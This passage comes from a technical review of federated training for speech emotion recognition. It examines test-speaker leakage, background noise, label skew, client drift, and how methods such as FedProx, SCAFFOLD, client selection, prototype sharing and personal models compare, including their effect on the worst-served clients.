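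The client sizes don't add up either. The two German clients hold about 214 clips each, which is all 428 German training clips. The mixed client has about 130 more German clips, which can only be copies of the other clients' clips or clips from the test set. The averages from ten-fold cross-validation also match the single-split results to two decimal places on both corpora, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

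The most likely explanation for a score near 99% is that the test speakers were also in the training data. With new speakers, the best model in Baah-Mensah and Owusu's audit reached 89.9% on EmoDB and 70.8% on RAVDESS, and Tawfik and colleagues themselves cite rates of about 60% to 72% for human listeners on RAVDESS. They argue that the model did not simply memorise its training data, because its accuracy on EmoDB fell gradually, to 88.8%, as they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. But a model that relied on familiar voices would also get worse gradually with less training data from those voices.

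Their cross-corpus test avoids this problem. They ran the model trained on EmoDB and RAVDESS, without further training, on 1,488 clips from CREMA-D, whose actors appear in neither training corpus. Accuracy dropped to 68.15% on six emotions. The test had 248 clips of each emotion, so accuracy and UAR should be identical, but the recalls they list average 67.0%. Either figure would be surprisingly good, since Zhang and colleagues' models scored about the same on only four emotions after training on CREMA-D itself. Because Tawfik and colleagues did not run a pooled model on CREMA-D, the result does not show how much accuracy federated training loses when the speakers and recording conditions are new.

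### Background noise

People's phones record in kitchens, cars and streets, whereas the recordings in these corpora are fairly clean. Zhang and colleagues repeated their federated training after adding white noise, a steady hiss, at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels. At these levels the speech has 10, 100 and 1,000 times the power of the noise. The table shows how many points of F1 score the model lost compared with federated training on clean recordings, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows how many rounds it needed to reach 65% on CREMA-D, as a multiple of the number needed with clean recordings.

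| Signal-to-noise ratio | Loss on IEMOCAP | Loss on CREMA-D | Rounds needed on CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 4.82 (2.78) | 1.58 (2.40) | 1.48 times |
| 20 dB | 5.56 (2.32) | 4.43 (2.40) | 1.73 times |
| 10 dB | 5.99 (1.90) | 9.11 (2.24) | not reached in 200 rounds |

On CREMA-D, accuracy falls steadily as noise increases, and even faint noise slows training by about half. On IEMOCAP, the faintest noise lowers accuracy almost as much as the loudest. Noise at 10 decibels on CREMA-D lowers accuracy several times as much as federated training does on clean speech, so for a real service the quality of the recordings could matter more than whether the developer pools them.

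Pervez and colleagues later cited this experiment as showing that noise and wrong labels do "disproportionate damage" to federated models compared with pooled ones, because a faulty update from one client spreads into the shared model. The experiment can't show this, because Zhang and colleagues trained pooled models only on clean recordings. Nobody knows how much accuracy a pooled model would have lost with the same noise. If it had lost nine points at 10 decibels on CREMA-D, as the federated model did, the noise would have harmed both equally. The labeling test also lacks a pooled model trained with the same wrong labels.

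The proposed mechanism may still be right, but testing it would require clients with different noise levels and, for a fair comparison, a pooled model trained on the same mixture of recordings. Zhang and colleagues used a single noise level in each run, so every client's recordings were about equally noisy. In real use, one phone might be in a quiet bedroom and another next to a motorway.

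## What happens when clients' speech and emotions differ?

Federated training works best when every client's recordings resemble a random sample of the whole. Real clients hold non-IID data. One person is often angry and another almost never is, and their voices, microphones and languages differ too. Giving each client a different speaker seems to lower FedAvg's score by a point or two. Giving each client only one or two emotions probably lowers it much more, although the studies behind these two findings used such different set-ups that their scores are hard to compare.

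### How clients can differ

The differences researchers have studied most are in voice and speaking style, because these arise automatically when each actor's recordings become one client's data. *EmoFedProto* (Nguyen-Duc, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anger, which a man may express with a low-pitched shout and a woman with a high-pitched exclamation.

The proportions of emotions can also differ between clients, which is called label skew. For example, a complaints line receives more angry calls than a booking line. Pervez and colleagues simulated label skew with a Dirichlet split. Feng and Narayanan (2022, *Semi-FedSER*) and Nguyen-Duc and colleagues instead removed all examples of some emotions from each client's data.

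FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data. If one user records 500 utterances and another records 10, the first gets 50 times the weight. Clients with faster hardware can also have more influence on the model. When Mohammadi and colleagues let their server apply each update as soon as it arrived, the most powerful devices contributed 6 to 10 times as many updates as the others. The emotions were evenly divided in that experiment, so it did not test what happens when people with faster devices also sound different from other users.

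Microphones and rooms also differ between clients. A call-centre headset sits next to the mouth, while a smart speaker may be across the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues used one noise level for all clients, so their noise tests did not cover this variation. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues came closer. They used Vietnamese clips from 27 films, television series and live broadcasts, and no two clients had clips from the same source. But the emotions in the clips also differed between clients, so the effect of the recording conditions can't be isolated.

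Recognisers that work across languages are hard to build because language and culture shape how people express emotion, according to *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026). Vietnamese uses six tones to distinguish words, so pitch carries meaning as well as emotion. Some clients also mix languages within a sentence, which is common in India, Singapore, Hong Kong and Macao, and the multilingual speech corpus *EM2LDL* (2025) covers this kind of speech. Even without federated training, recognisers often do worse on a corpus they were not trained on, as *Large Language Models Meet Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

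There is little evidence on federated training across languages. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues used Vietnamese and German but trained a separate model for each. Tawfik and colleagues trained one model on German and English clients, but the recording studio and the list of emotions also differed between the two languages, and the test speakers had probably also appeared in the training data. Pervez and colleagues leave multilingual training to future work.

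Finally, people apply labels differently. One user may call mild irritation "angry", while another keeps the word for shouting. *FedVCPL-Diff* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names inconsistent labelling as an obstacle to federated SER. In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues deliberately changed some training labels. With 30% of labels wrong, F1 fell by 4.7 points on CREMA-D and 9.6 on IEMOCAP, and with half wrong it fell by 8.7 and 19.4. They seem to have applied the same pattern of errors to the whole corpus. Users with different standards would instead train the shared model on conflicting labels, and the effect of that remains untested.

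### Client drift

Differing data harm FedAvg mainly through client drift. Suppose a model has a single parameter, $w$, and two clients have equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is lowest at 0 and client B's at 4, and B's loss has three times the curvature, so it rises faster on either side of its minimum:

$$L_A(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 \qquad L_B(w) = \tfrac{3}{2}(w-4)^2$$

Pooled training minimises the sum of the two clients' losses. The losses have slopes $w$ for A and $3(w-4)$ for B, which cancel at $w = 3$. This is closer to B's minimum, at $w = 4$, than to A's, at $w = 0$, because B's loss rises faster than A's as $w$ moves away from each client's minimum.

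Now suppose each client trains until it minimizes its own loss. A returns 0, B returns 4, and the server averages them to 2. The combined loss there is 8, compared with 6 at the pooled optimum. Further rounds don't help, because the clients return to 0 and 4 wherever they start. The average is wrong because the server receives only the location of each client's minimum, not how steeply the loss rises around it. If both losses had the same curvature, the average would match the pooled optimum even though the clients' minima differ.

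The number of local steps matters too. If each client takes one gradient step per round, B's steeper slope gives it more influence, and the shared model settles at 3. The more steps clients take between averages, the further the result moves towards 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, it settles at these values:

| Local steps per round | Final value of $w$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.68 |
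| 10 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 2.13 |
| Until fully trained | 2.00 |

SER simulations with only a few local training steps may underestimate the drift in a service where clients have more speech and train for longer between rounds.

Missing emotions cause an especially strong form of drift. A classifier normally adds a fixed offset, $b_c$, to its score for each emotion $c$. With the usual loss, the gradient for that offset on client $k$ is

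$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial b_c} = \bar{p}_{k,c} - s_{k,c}$$

where $\bar{p}_{k,c}$ is the average probability that the model gives to the emotion and $s_{k,c}$ is the emotion's actual share of the client's clips. If a quarter of the clips are sad, the offset stops moving once the model gives sadness an average probability of a quarter. If none are sad, the gradient is always positive, and every step lowers the score for sadness. The client has no reason to stop, because on its own data a model that never answers "sad" is never wrong to do so.

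### The Dirichlet split

To simulate label skew, researchers usually draw each client's mix of emotions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. In the version that *Debunking Optimization Myths in Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes, each client gets its own draw:

$$(p_1, \dots, p_C) \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)$$

Here $C$ is the number of emotions and $p_c$ is the share of the client's clips with emotion $c$. A small α makes most draws lopsided. The table shows this effect, calculated for four emotions. The last column gives the chance that two clips picked at random from one client have the same emotion.

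| α | Share of the commonest emotion on a median client | Emotions with at least 5% of a client's clips, on average | Chance that two clips match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.7 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2.9 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 3.4 | 40% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 4.0 | 25% |

At α = 0.1, a client with 100 clips might have 92 angry ones, seven neutral, one happy and none sad. The split is still far from even at α = 1.0, where the average client with 100 clips has 52 of its most common emotion and 27, 15 and 6 of the others. At α = 0.5, two clips drawn at random from the same client would share an emotion half the time, though Pervez and colleagues describe this value as approaching an even mix. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses α = 1,000 for its even split.

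Pervez and colleagues apply the distribution the other way round, drawing for each emotion the shares of its clips that go to each of 30 clients. The resulting mixes of emotions are similar to those in the table, but the clients also get very different amounts of data. The IEMOCAP training set covers three of the five recording sessions, or roughly 1,770 clips, an average of about 59 per client. At α = 0.1, about a quarter of the clients would have fewer than five clips unless the software set a minimum. The experiment therefore tests differences in emotions and in amount of data together.

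### Two results that seem to conflict

When Tsouvalas and colleagues gave each device one speaker's data instead of a random share of IEMOCAP, FedAvg's UAR fell by one point on new speakers and two on known ones. They concluded that "highly non-i.i.d. speaker distributions have minor effect" on federated SER.

Their other runs also suggest that the speaker split made little difference. When only a tenth of the clips had labels, the speaker split scored 0.2 points lower on new speakers and 1.6 lower on known ones. When the model also trained on pseudo-labels, the speaker split scored 2.9 points higher on new speakers and 0.7 higher on known ones. These differences are small and go in both directions, though Tsouvalas and colleagues give no standard deviations.

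The comparison is imperfect because the random split used ten devices and the speaker split used eight. Eight devices make sense in the test on new speakers, which holds out two of the ten actors. In the test on known speakers, however, all ten actors should be in the training data. If two of them had no device, the model would have been tested partly on speakers it wasn't trained on, which could explain some of the two-point loss. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, federated training on a speaker split also showed no visible loss compared with pooled training.

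Pervez and colleagues got much lower scores. At α = 0.1, FedAvg had a UAR of 39.4% on IEMOCAP, where guessing among four emotions would give 25%, and 34.6% on CREMA-D, where guessing among six would give 16.7%. The standard deviations over three runs were 8.4 and 7.7 points. Accuracy also varied greatly between clients. On IEMOCAP, the lowest client accuracy was 24%, and the disparity between clients was 70 points. A client with mostly one emotion has an accuracy close to the model's recall for that emotion, so these figures suggest that the model recognised some emotions well and others hardly at all.

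An obvious explanation is that a speaker split leaves every client with all the emotions, while a Dirichlet split with a small α removes most of them from each client. This would matter because, under the offset formula, the offsets become more similar when all the actors perform the same emotions, even if their voices differ, and less similar when clients lack different emotions.

Experiments that change only α also support the explanation that label skew holds FedAvg back. Pervez and colleagues compared FedAvg with their own method, which chooses clients partly by how much their models differ, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Their method led by 4.3 to 10.7 points at 0.1, but at 0.5 and 1.0 the differences were small and neither method was consistently ahead. This pattern fits the explanation, though the shrinking lead does not show how many points FedAvg gained. Zhang and colleagues measured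 the change in FedAvg's score directly, but on another task, recognising ten kinds of street sound. When they lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1, FedAvg's F1 score fell from 59.2% to 52.5% with 10 clients per round and from 59.5% to 54.0% with 25. Scores varied by 4 to 7 points between test splits, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Does losing an emotion explain the gap?

A drop of about six points would not explain the 20-point gap between the two IEMOCAP results. Two other studies used intermediate splits. Feng and Narayanan gave each client one speaker's recordings, with only three of the four emotions. Across five sets of acoustic features, FedAvg's UAR was 3.6 to 5.4 points below pooled training on IEMOCAP and 2.2 to 5.2 points below on MSP-Improv. Tsouvalas and colleagues split the data by speaker without removing any emotions, and the gap on new speakers was 3.0 points. Removing one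 emotion per client therefore seems to do only modest harm, but this skew is mild. If the three remaining emotions are equally common, two clips from the same client share an emotion 33% of the time, less often than at α = 1.0.

Nguyen-Duc and colleagues went further, giving each of four clients only two or three emotions out of five in Vietnamese or seven in German. FedAvg still reached an accuracy of 75.8% in Vietnamese and 82.4% in German, with standard deviations of 14.7 and 10.2 points. Much of this result comes from how the models were tested. Each client's test clips covered the same two or three emotions as its training clips, so a model could do well on a client without recognising the rest. Each client also had only about six to ten test clips, since there were about 15 clips per emotion and a fifth were held out. Pervez and colleagues instead tested one shared model on all the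 emotions, which is much harder after training on clients with skewed data.

The two conflicting IEMOCAP experiments also differ in many ways besides the split:

| | Speaker split (Tsouvalas and colleagues) | Dirichlet split (Pervez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers in training | 8 | 6 |
| Clients | 8, one speaker each | 30, with mixed speakers |
| Clients per round | 80% | 8 of 30 |
| Local passes per round | 1 | 2, 4 or 8 |
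| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Features | Mel-spectrogram | MFCCs |
| Normalisation in the network | Group | Batch |
| Test speakers | Each session in turn | One session |
| UAR with FedAvg | 59.55% | 39.4% |

Several of these differences would lower the score of Pervez and colleagues even without label skew. Their model learned from fewer speakers, and more local passes allow more drift. The low learning rate may also have left the model undertrained, although UAR did not rise steadily when they extended training from 60 to 120 rounds. They report no pooled result, which would have shown how well their network could perform on this data.

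Batch normalisation is another likely cause. It rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of clips. If nearly all the clips in a batch are angry, subtracting the average removes some of what marks them as angry. Group normalisation rescales each clip separately, so the other clips have no influence.

Rescaling a client's input features has a similar drawback, because it suits clients with all the emotions much better than clients with one. Feng and Narayanan rescaled every client's features, which removes differences such as one speaker's naturally higher voice. Suppose a man's pitch averages 120 hertz when he is neutral and 180 when he is angry. If his phone has equal numbers of neutral and angry clips, his average is 150, and the angry clips stand out as high. If it has only angry clips, his average is 180, and after rescaling their pitch looks as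 ordinary as that of neutral clips on someone else's phone.

Scores can also be low without severe label skew. Yüksel did not deliberately skew the emotions, yet FedAvg had a UAR of only 31.4% on IEMOCAP. The likely causes are the small network and the features, which reduced each utterance to 40 numbers averaged over time.

SCAFFOLD, a training method that corrects for drift, provides the best evidence of how large the drift is. In experiments by Pervez and colleagues, it reached 50.1% on the same Dirichlet split, 10.7 points more than FedAvg. Drift therefore seems to explain about half of the 20-point gap between the two studies, give or take five points of random error in the comparison of SCAFFOLD with FedAvg. The rest could come from any of the differences in the table, or from drift that SCAFFOLD did not correct. Separating these causes would require training one model on the same IEMOCAP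 clips with a random split, a speaker split and several Dirichlet splits.

### Which split resembles real users?

Neither split represents the speech on real phones well. Most everyday speech is probably close to neutral, but neutral clips make up only 37% of the IEMOCAP subset and 45% of the MSP-Improv subset, so splitting these corpora by speaker gives every phone far more anger and sadness than its owner would normally express. A Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 creates phones whose clips are almost all angry, and in the version used by Pervez and colleagues, those clips come from several people.

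If 85% of each user's speech were instead neutral and 5% each were happy, sad and angry, two clips from the same phone would have the same emotion label 73% of the time, nearly as often as at α = 0.1. But the most common emotion would be the same on every phone, so the clients would differ much less and there would be less drift. The main difficulty would be the shortage of emotional examples. A phone with 50 clips would have two or three angry ones on average, and a phone with 20 would have a 36% chance of having none.

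Strong label skew is more plausible between organisations. A crisis line and a hotel booking line could have very different mixes of emotions. Each would have many speakers, like the clients in Pervez and colleagues' study. Each would also have thousands of recordings, so it could take hundreds of local steps per round, which would increase the drift.

A more realistic phone simulation would keep each speaker on a separate client and sample each client's mix of emotions around a mostly neutral average. A Dirichlet distribution can do this if neutral gets a larger parameter than the other emotions. The existing corpora are barely large enough for this. IEMOCAP has about 110 neutral clips per speaker in the usual subset, so at 85% neutral each client would have only about six clips of each other emotion. CREMA-D has so few neutral clips per actor that each client would have at most one clip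 of each other emotion.

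## Which methods recover accuracy when client data differ?

SCAFFOLD, which corrects every local training step for drift, has the best record in emotion recognition. It scored higher than FedAvg in all 14 comparisons from three studies, by about two to five points where each client lacked one emotion and by more than ten under severe label skew. Other methods limit how far local models can move from the shared model, choose which clients train, exchange average features instead of models, or give each client its own model. The evidence for these methods is weaker. A method that raises the average score can still give some clients worse results.

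### A penalty for leaving the shared model

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a term to each client's loss that grows with the distance from the model the server sent:

$$h_k(w) = L_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

Each local step then becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(g_k(w) + \mu\,(w - w_t)\big)$$

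The added term pulls the local model back towards $w_t$, and the pull grows as the model moves further away. A larger $\mu$ strengthens the pull, and $\mu = 0$ gives FedAvg.

The earlier example of drift had two clients, with losses lowest at 0 and 4. Pooled training settled at 3, but FedAvg settled at 2 if the clients trained fully in every round. With FedProx and full local training, the same example gives these results:

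| $\mu$ | Final value of $w$ | Share of the remaining distance covered per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.40 | 63% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.99 | 2% |

Increasing FedProx's penalty on moving away from the global model brings the trained model closer to the optimum for the pooled data but slows training, much as taking fewer local steps does. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) calculated in *SCAFFOLD* that FedProx has no theoretical advantage over FedAvg when the clients' best models nearly coincide and their gradients have no sampling noise.

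Li, Sahu and colleagues reported that FedProx was on average 22 points more accurate than FedAvg on highly varied data, none of it emotional speech. Some of that gain may come from FedProx's use of unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg discards. The gains in emotion recognition are smaller. FedProx scored 1.8 and 5.7 points above FedAvg in the experiments by Pervez and colleagues, and 4.2 and 3.4 points above it in those by Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, all within the random variation. In Yüksel's experiments, the two methods had identical accuracy and standard deviation, as one would expect if $\mu$ was too small to affect training.

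### Correcting each step for drift

SCAFFOLD doesn't hold the clients back. It changes the direction in which they move. Each client keeps a correction term $c_k$, an estimate of its own typical gradient, and the server keeps $c$, an estimate of the average gradient over all clients. A local step replaces the first with the second:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(g_k(w) - c_k + c\big)$$

After $S$ local steps, the client updates its correction using the distance it has moved:

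$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - c + \frac{w_t - w_k}{S\eta}$$

Here $w_k$ is the client's model at the end of the round. The fraction is the average corrected step, so adding $c_k$ and subtracting $c$ gives the client's average gradient for the round.

In the two-client example, the gradients at the pooled optimum of 3 are $+3$ for client A and $-3$ for client B, so $c_A = 3$, $c_B = -3$ and $c = 0$. Client A's corrected gradient is $w - 3$ and client B's is $3(w-4) + 3 = 3(w - 3)$. Both are zero at 3, so both clients move toward the pooled optimum however long they train. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction as the one that makes every client's gradient zero at the shared optimum.

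The method doubles the traffic because clients also send and receive a correction as large as the model. Uploading a whole encoder and classifier would therefore take 764 MB instead of 382 MB. Each client also has to store $c_k$ between rounds. In a service with hundreds of thousands of phones, most would join once or never, so a phone would rarely have a correction from a previous round.

The most encouraging results come from Feng and Narayanan (2022), who ran pooled training, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD on fully labelled data as baselines for their own method. They split each speaker's recordings into four parts, kept three of the four emotions in each part, and treated each part as one client. They trained for 500 rounds, using a tenth of the clients and one local pass in each round, and averaged the results over five sets of new test speakers. The last four feature sets in the table come from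 pretrained speech encoders.

| Corpus | Features | Pooled UAR (%) | Loss with FedAvg (points) | Loss with SCAFFOLD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Emo-Base | 61.8 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| IEMOCAP | APC | 66.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| IEMOCAP | DeCoAR 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| IEMOCAP | TERA | 65.4 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| IEMOCAP | DistilHuBERT | 68.2 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| MSP-Improv | Emo-Base | 48.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
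| MSP-Improv | APC | 53.6 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| MSP-Improv | DeCoAR 2.0 | 54.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| MSP-Improv | TERA | 53.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| MSP-Improv | DistilHuBERT | 55.7 | 4.4 | 0.3 |

On average, FedAvg lost 4.3 points and SCAFFOLD lost 0.5, so SCAFFOLD recovered nearly 90% of the loss. Feng and Narayanan give no standard deviations, and the five comparisons on each corpus are not independent because they share the same speakers, but SCAFFOLD lost less than FedAvg in every comparison.

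It is less clear that drift explains the gain. With about 74 utterances per client and batches of 16, a client took only around four small steps before the server averaged the models, so its model had little opportunity to drift. The gain may instead arise because only about three of 32 IEMOCAP clients trained in each round. FedAvg's model would lean towards the three clients just sampled, while SCAFFOLD's shared correction includes information from the others. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD is relatively unaffected by such sampling.

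A third possible explanation is that a scaling error raised the score by lengthening the training steps. In the original algorithm, the server adds up the changes in the clients' corrections and divides by the total number of clients. The pseudocode in Feng and Narayanan's paper divides by the number that took part in the round, which is a tenth of the total. That would make the shared correction about ten times too large and lengthen every training step. With a learning rate as low as 0.0001, longer steps could themselves raise the score. The code they ran may differ from the pseudocode, but a FedAvg run with a higher learning rate would have tested this explanation.

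### Choosing which clients train

Client selection changes which clients take part and leaves local training unchanged. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2020) presents Power-of-Choice, which favours clients on whose data the current model does badly. The server draws candidates at random, with clients that have more data more likely to be drawn. It sends them the model, each candidate returns its loss, and those with the highest losses train. If the server draws only as many candidates as it needs for training, the selection is random. Cho and colleagues showed mathematically that drawing more candidates speeds up training but can permanently bias the final model towards clients with high losses.

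*Oort* (2020) also takes speed into account. Its score for client $k$ is

$$U_k = n_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell_i^2} \times \left(\frac{T}{t_k}\right)^{a}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on utterance $i$, $t_k$ the client's training time and $T$ the developer's preferred time. The last factor applies only to clients slower than $T$, and $a$ sets how heavily it counts. Suppose a phone has 50 utterances with a loss of 1.2 each, which gives 60. If it takes 120 seconds when the developer prefers 60, and $a = 2$, its score falls to 15. A fast phone with 20 utterances and a loss of 0.8 scores 16 and goes first, although the model has more to learn from the slow one.

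Wrongly labelled clips also produce high loss, so *Oort* caps the scores and stops selecting a client after a set number of rounds. It reserves some places for clients that have never trained.

Fuzzy-FedAvg, Pervez and colleagues' method, rates each client from 1 to 5 on accuracy, speed and diversity, which is how far its model has diverged from the shared one. The server multiplies the three ratings by weights and selects the clients with the highest totals. With weights of 6, 0 and 3, a client rated 4, 2 and 5 would score 24 + 0 + 15 = 39. The server learns the weights by trial and error from the shared model's progress, and also uses them when it averages the updates. Clients that have just trained skip the next three rounds. The accuracy rating favours clients for which the model works well, whereas Power-of-Choice favours those for which it works badly.

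Pervez and colleagues compared six methods on the severely skewed Dirichlet split (α = 0.1). Each method ran for 80 rounds, with eight of the 30 clients taking part in each round. The figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations for UAR in brackets. Training time is simulated, and the worst client is the one on which the model is least accurate.

| Corpus | Method | UAR (%) | Training time (seconds) | Worst client's accuracy (%) |
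|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | FedAvg | 39.4 (8.4) | 669 | 24.1 |
| IEMOCAP | FedProx | 41.2 (4.4) | 482 | 21.5 |
| IEMOCAP | SCAFFOLD | 50.1 (2.9) | 432 | 20.9 |
| IEMOCAP | Power-of-Choice | 50.3 (3.8) | 374 | 38.6 |
| IEMOCAP | Oort | 36.5 (4.2) | 468 | 23.8 |
| IEMOCAP | Fuzzy-FedAvg | 43.7 (6.0) | 505 | 19.1 |
| CREMA-D | FedAvg | 34.6 (7.7) | 1,236 | 18.7 |
| CREMA-D | FedProx | 40.3 (3.9) | 854 | 24.1 |
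| CREMA-D | SCAFFOLD | 47.9 (1.2) | 783 | 9.4 |
| CREMA-D | Power-of-Choice | 41.3 (3.2) | 883 | 12.8 |
| CREMA-D | Oort | 37.8 (5.6) | 845 | 16.4 |
| CREMA-D | Fuzzy-FedAvg | 41.8 (2.9) | 616 | 17.4 |

SCAFFOLD's lead on CREMA-D is the most reliable result, at 6.1 points above the next best method with a standard error of about 1.8 points if the runs were independent. On IEMOCAP, SCAFFOLD tied with Power-of-Choice. Fuzzy-FedAvg beat FedAvg by 4.3 points on IEMOCAP (standard error about six points) and by 7.2 points on CREMA-D (about five). Oort did poorly, perhaps because it had so few clients to choose from. Its developers tested it by selecting 100 clients from more than 14,000.

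Another table in the same study casts doubt on the finer rankings. Pervez and colleagues varied six settings of Fuzzy-FedAvg one at a time on IEMOCAP, always with the same seed. The table reports the nominal configuration once for each setting, so those six results should be identical, but they are 34.0%, 43.7%, 40.9%, 43.7%, 45.3% and 47.3%. This 13.3-point range is wider than most gaps between methods, and almost as wide as the 13.8 points between the best and worst of the six methods on that corpus.

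Chance may not be the only reason the nominal runs differ from the main comparison. The nominal runs took between 357 and 417 seconds, while the three runs in the main comparison averaged 505 seconds with a standard deviation of 25, so none of those three can have taken less than about 476. One variant, which explored new weights at random instead of according to the reward, reached 55.6%, more than any method in the main comparison. Each setting was run only once, so this result could be due to a better design or to chance.

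Tests of the method's components also give mixed support to its central idea. With MFCC features on IEMOCAP, UAR rose from 43.7% to 46.9% without the learned weights and to 48.5% without the diversity rating. Both helped on CREMA-D, but the simplest component, making clients sit out after training, seems to matter more there, since UAR fell from 41.8% to 29.8% without it.

### Sharing class averages instead of models

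Clients can also exchange a summary of what each emotion looks like to their models. Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, call this summary a prototype. A network turns each utterance into a list of numbers, its embedding, before classifying it. Client $k$'s prototype for emotion $j$ is the average embedding of its $n_{k,j}$ utterances with that label:

$$C_k^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n_{k,j}} \sum_{x \in D_{k,j}} f_k(x)$$

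Here $D_{k,j}$ is the set of those utterances and $f_k$ is the part of the client's network that computes embeddings. The server averages the prototypes for each emotion over the clients that have it and returns the results, $\bar{C}^{(j)}$. Each client then trains on

$$L_k + \lambda \sum_j d\big(\bar{C}^{(j)}, C_k^{(j)}\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the client's prototypes must match the shared ones. Nobody averages any parameters, so clients can use networks of different designs, and a client without sad utterances simply sends no prototype for sadness.

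Nguyen-Duc and colleagues used embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so each prototype sent takes 4 KB, whereas sending their network of roughly 300 million parameters would take more than 1 GB.

Averaging can go wrong if people express an emotion in distinct ways. If the prototypes for anger form one group at −1 and another at +1, their average is 0, where there may be no angry speech at all. EmoFedProto, which Nguyen-Duc and colleagues published in April 2026, sorts the prototypes for each emotion into at most two clusters, averages within each cluster, and pulls each client towards the nearer average. With four clients, they got these accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets:

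| Method | Vietnamese, 5 emotions (%) | German, 7 emotions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 75.8 (14.7) | 82.4 (10.2) |
| FedProx | 80.0 (12.4) | 85.8 (5.9) |
| SCAFFOLD | 83.3 (10.0) | 86.6 (12.2) |
| FedProto | 82.5 (14.7) | 83.3 (12.2) |
| EmoFedProto | 87.5 (8.3) | 86.6 (12.2) |

EmoFedProto scored five points above FedProto in Vietnamese but tied with SCAFFOLD in German. The four clients together have so few test clips that a five-point difference amounts to one or two clips.

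The cluster-based explanation is also hard to reconcile with the set-up. Four clients with two or three emotions each have at most 12 prototypes in total, or an average of 2.4 for each of the five emotions in the Vietnamese data. When only two clients have an emotion, splitting their prototypes into two clusters returns each client's own prototype, so they share nothing. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues blame this problem for the drop to 81.6% with four clusters, but it must already affect many emotions with two clusters. The gain may therefore come from weaker sharing or from chance.

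They also compare their 87% in Vietnamese with 83% and 86% for two pooled systems from earlier work. The comparison is uneven because each client's test covered only its own two or three emotions.

FedVCPL-Diff, from Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), exchanges features that describe speech on three scales: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how energetic it is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker feels). The server produces shared features with a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by gradually removing noise, rather than averaging the clients' contributions. Each client then uses the shared features as reference points for adjusting its own model. Continuous scales might help when users label emotions inconsistently, but this depends on how the clients obtain their ratings. The paper's abstract reports significant gains over four common federated methods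 and over clients training alone, but gives no scores.

### A separate model for each client

Prototype methods already leave each client with its own model. The general aim of personalisation is to find a set of models $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} L_k(w_k)$$

In the two-client example, A would keep 0 and B would keep 4, and neither would lose anything. But this formula doesn't connect the clients, so each is effectively training alone, and a phone with two or three angry clips cannot learn much about anger that way. Practical methods therefore share parameters between clients. A client can start from the shared model and train a little further on its own speech, or share the encoder's parameters and keep a private classifier.

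Personal models make sense for emotion recognition because people's normal voices differ so much. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition for people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to articulate.

Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested two averaging methods that give speakers partly separate models. Compared with regularised FedAvg, these methods reduced the word error rate by up to 0.99 percentage points on one corpus, from about 31%, and by up to 0.56 points on another, from about 12%. The gains were statistically significant but small, even for speakers who differ greatly.

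Label skew can make personal emotion models look better in tests than they are. At α = 0.1, a personal model that always predicted its client's most common emotion would be 92% accurate on a median client. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues also didn't include clients that trained alone, so their results don't show how much exchanging prototypes helped. And a new user with no labelled speech has no personal model.

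### What the average hides

Correcting drift makes the shared model better for the clients as a whole, but it can make the model worse for some of them. In the two-client example, moving from FedAvg's result to the pooled optimum cuts client B's loss from 6 to 1.5 but raises client A's from 2 to 4.5.

In the six-method comparison, SCAFFOLD had the highest UAR on CREMA-D but the lowest accuracy for the worst client. That accuracy was 9.4%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six emotions, compared with 18.7% for FedAvg and 24.1% for FedProx. SCAFFOLD's worst client probably has mainly clips of an emotion that the model seldom recognises.

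Power-of-Choice had mixed results for the worst-performing clients, even though it repeatedly selects clients with high losses. Its worst client reached 38.6% on IEMOCAP, far above the worst clients under the other methods, but only 12.8% on CREMA-D. Pervez and colleagues found that it also distributed training across clients much less evenly than random selection did.

None of these figures shows how accurate the model is for the worst-served speaker. The clients in that comparison mix several people's recordings, and Pervez and colleagues note that their fairness measures do not cover demographic groups. An average of 70% over 20 speakers could mean that everyone gets about 70%, or that 18 people get 75% and two get 25%. Those two might share an accent, an age group or a speech disorder. Reporting each test speaker's score would reveal such gaps and take no extra work, since the corpora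 already identify the speakers.

### What slow devices do to the result

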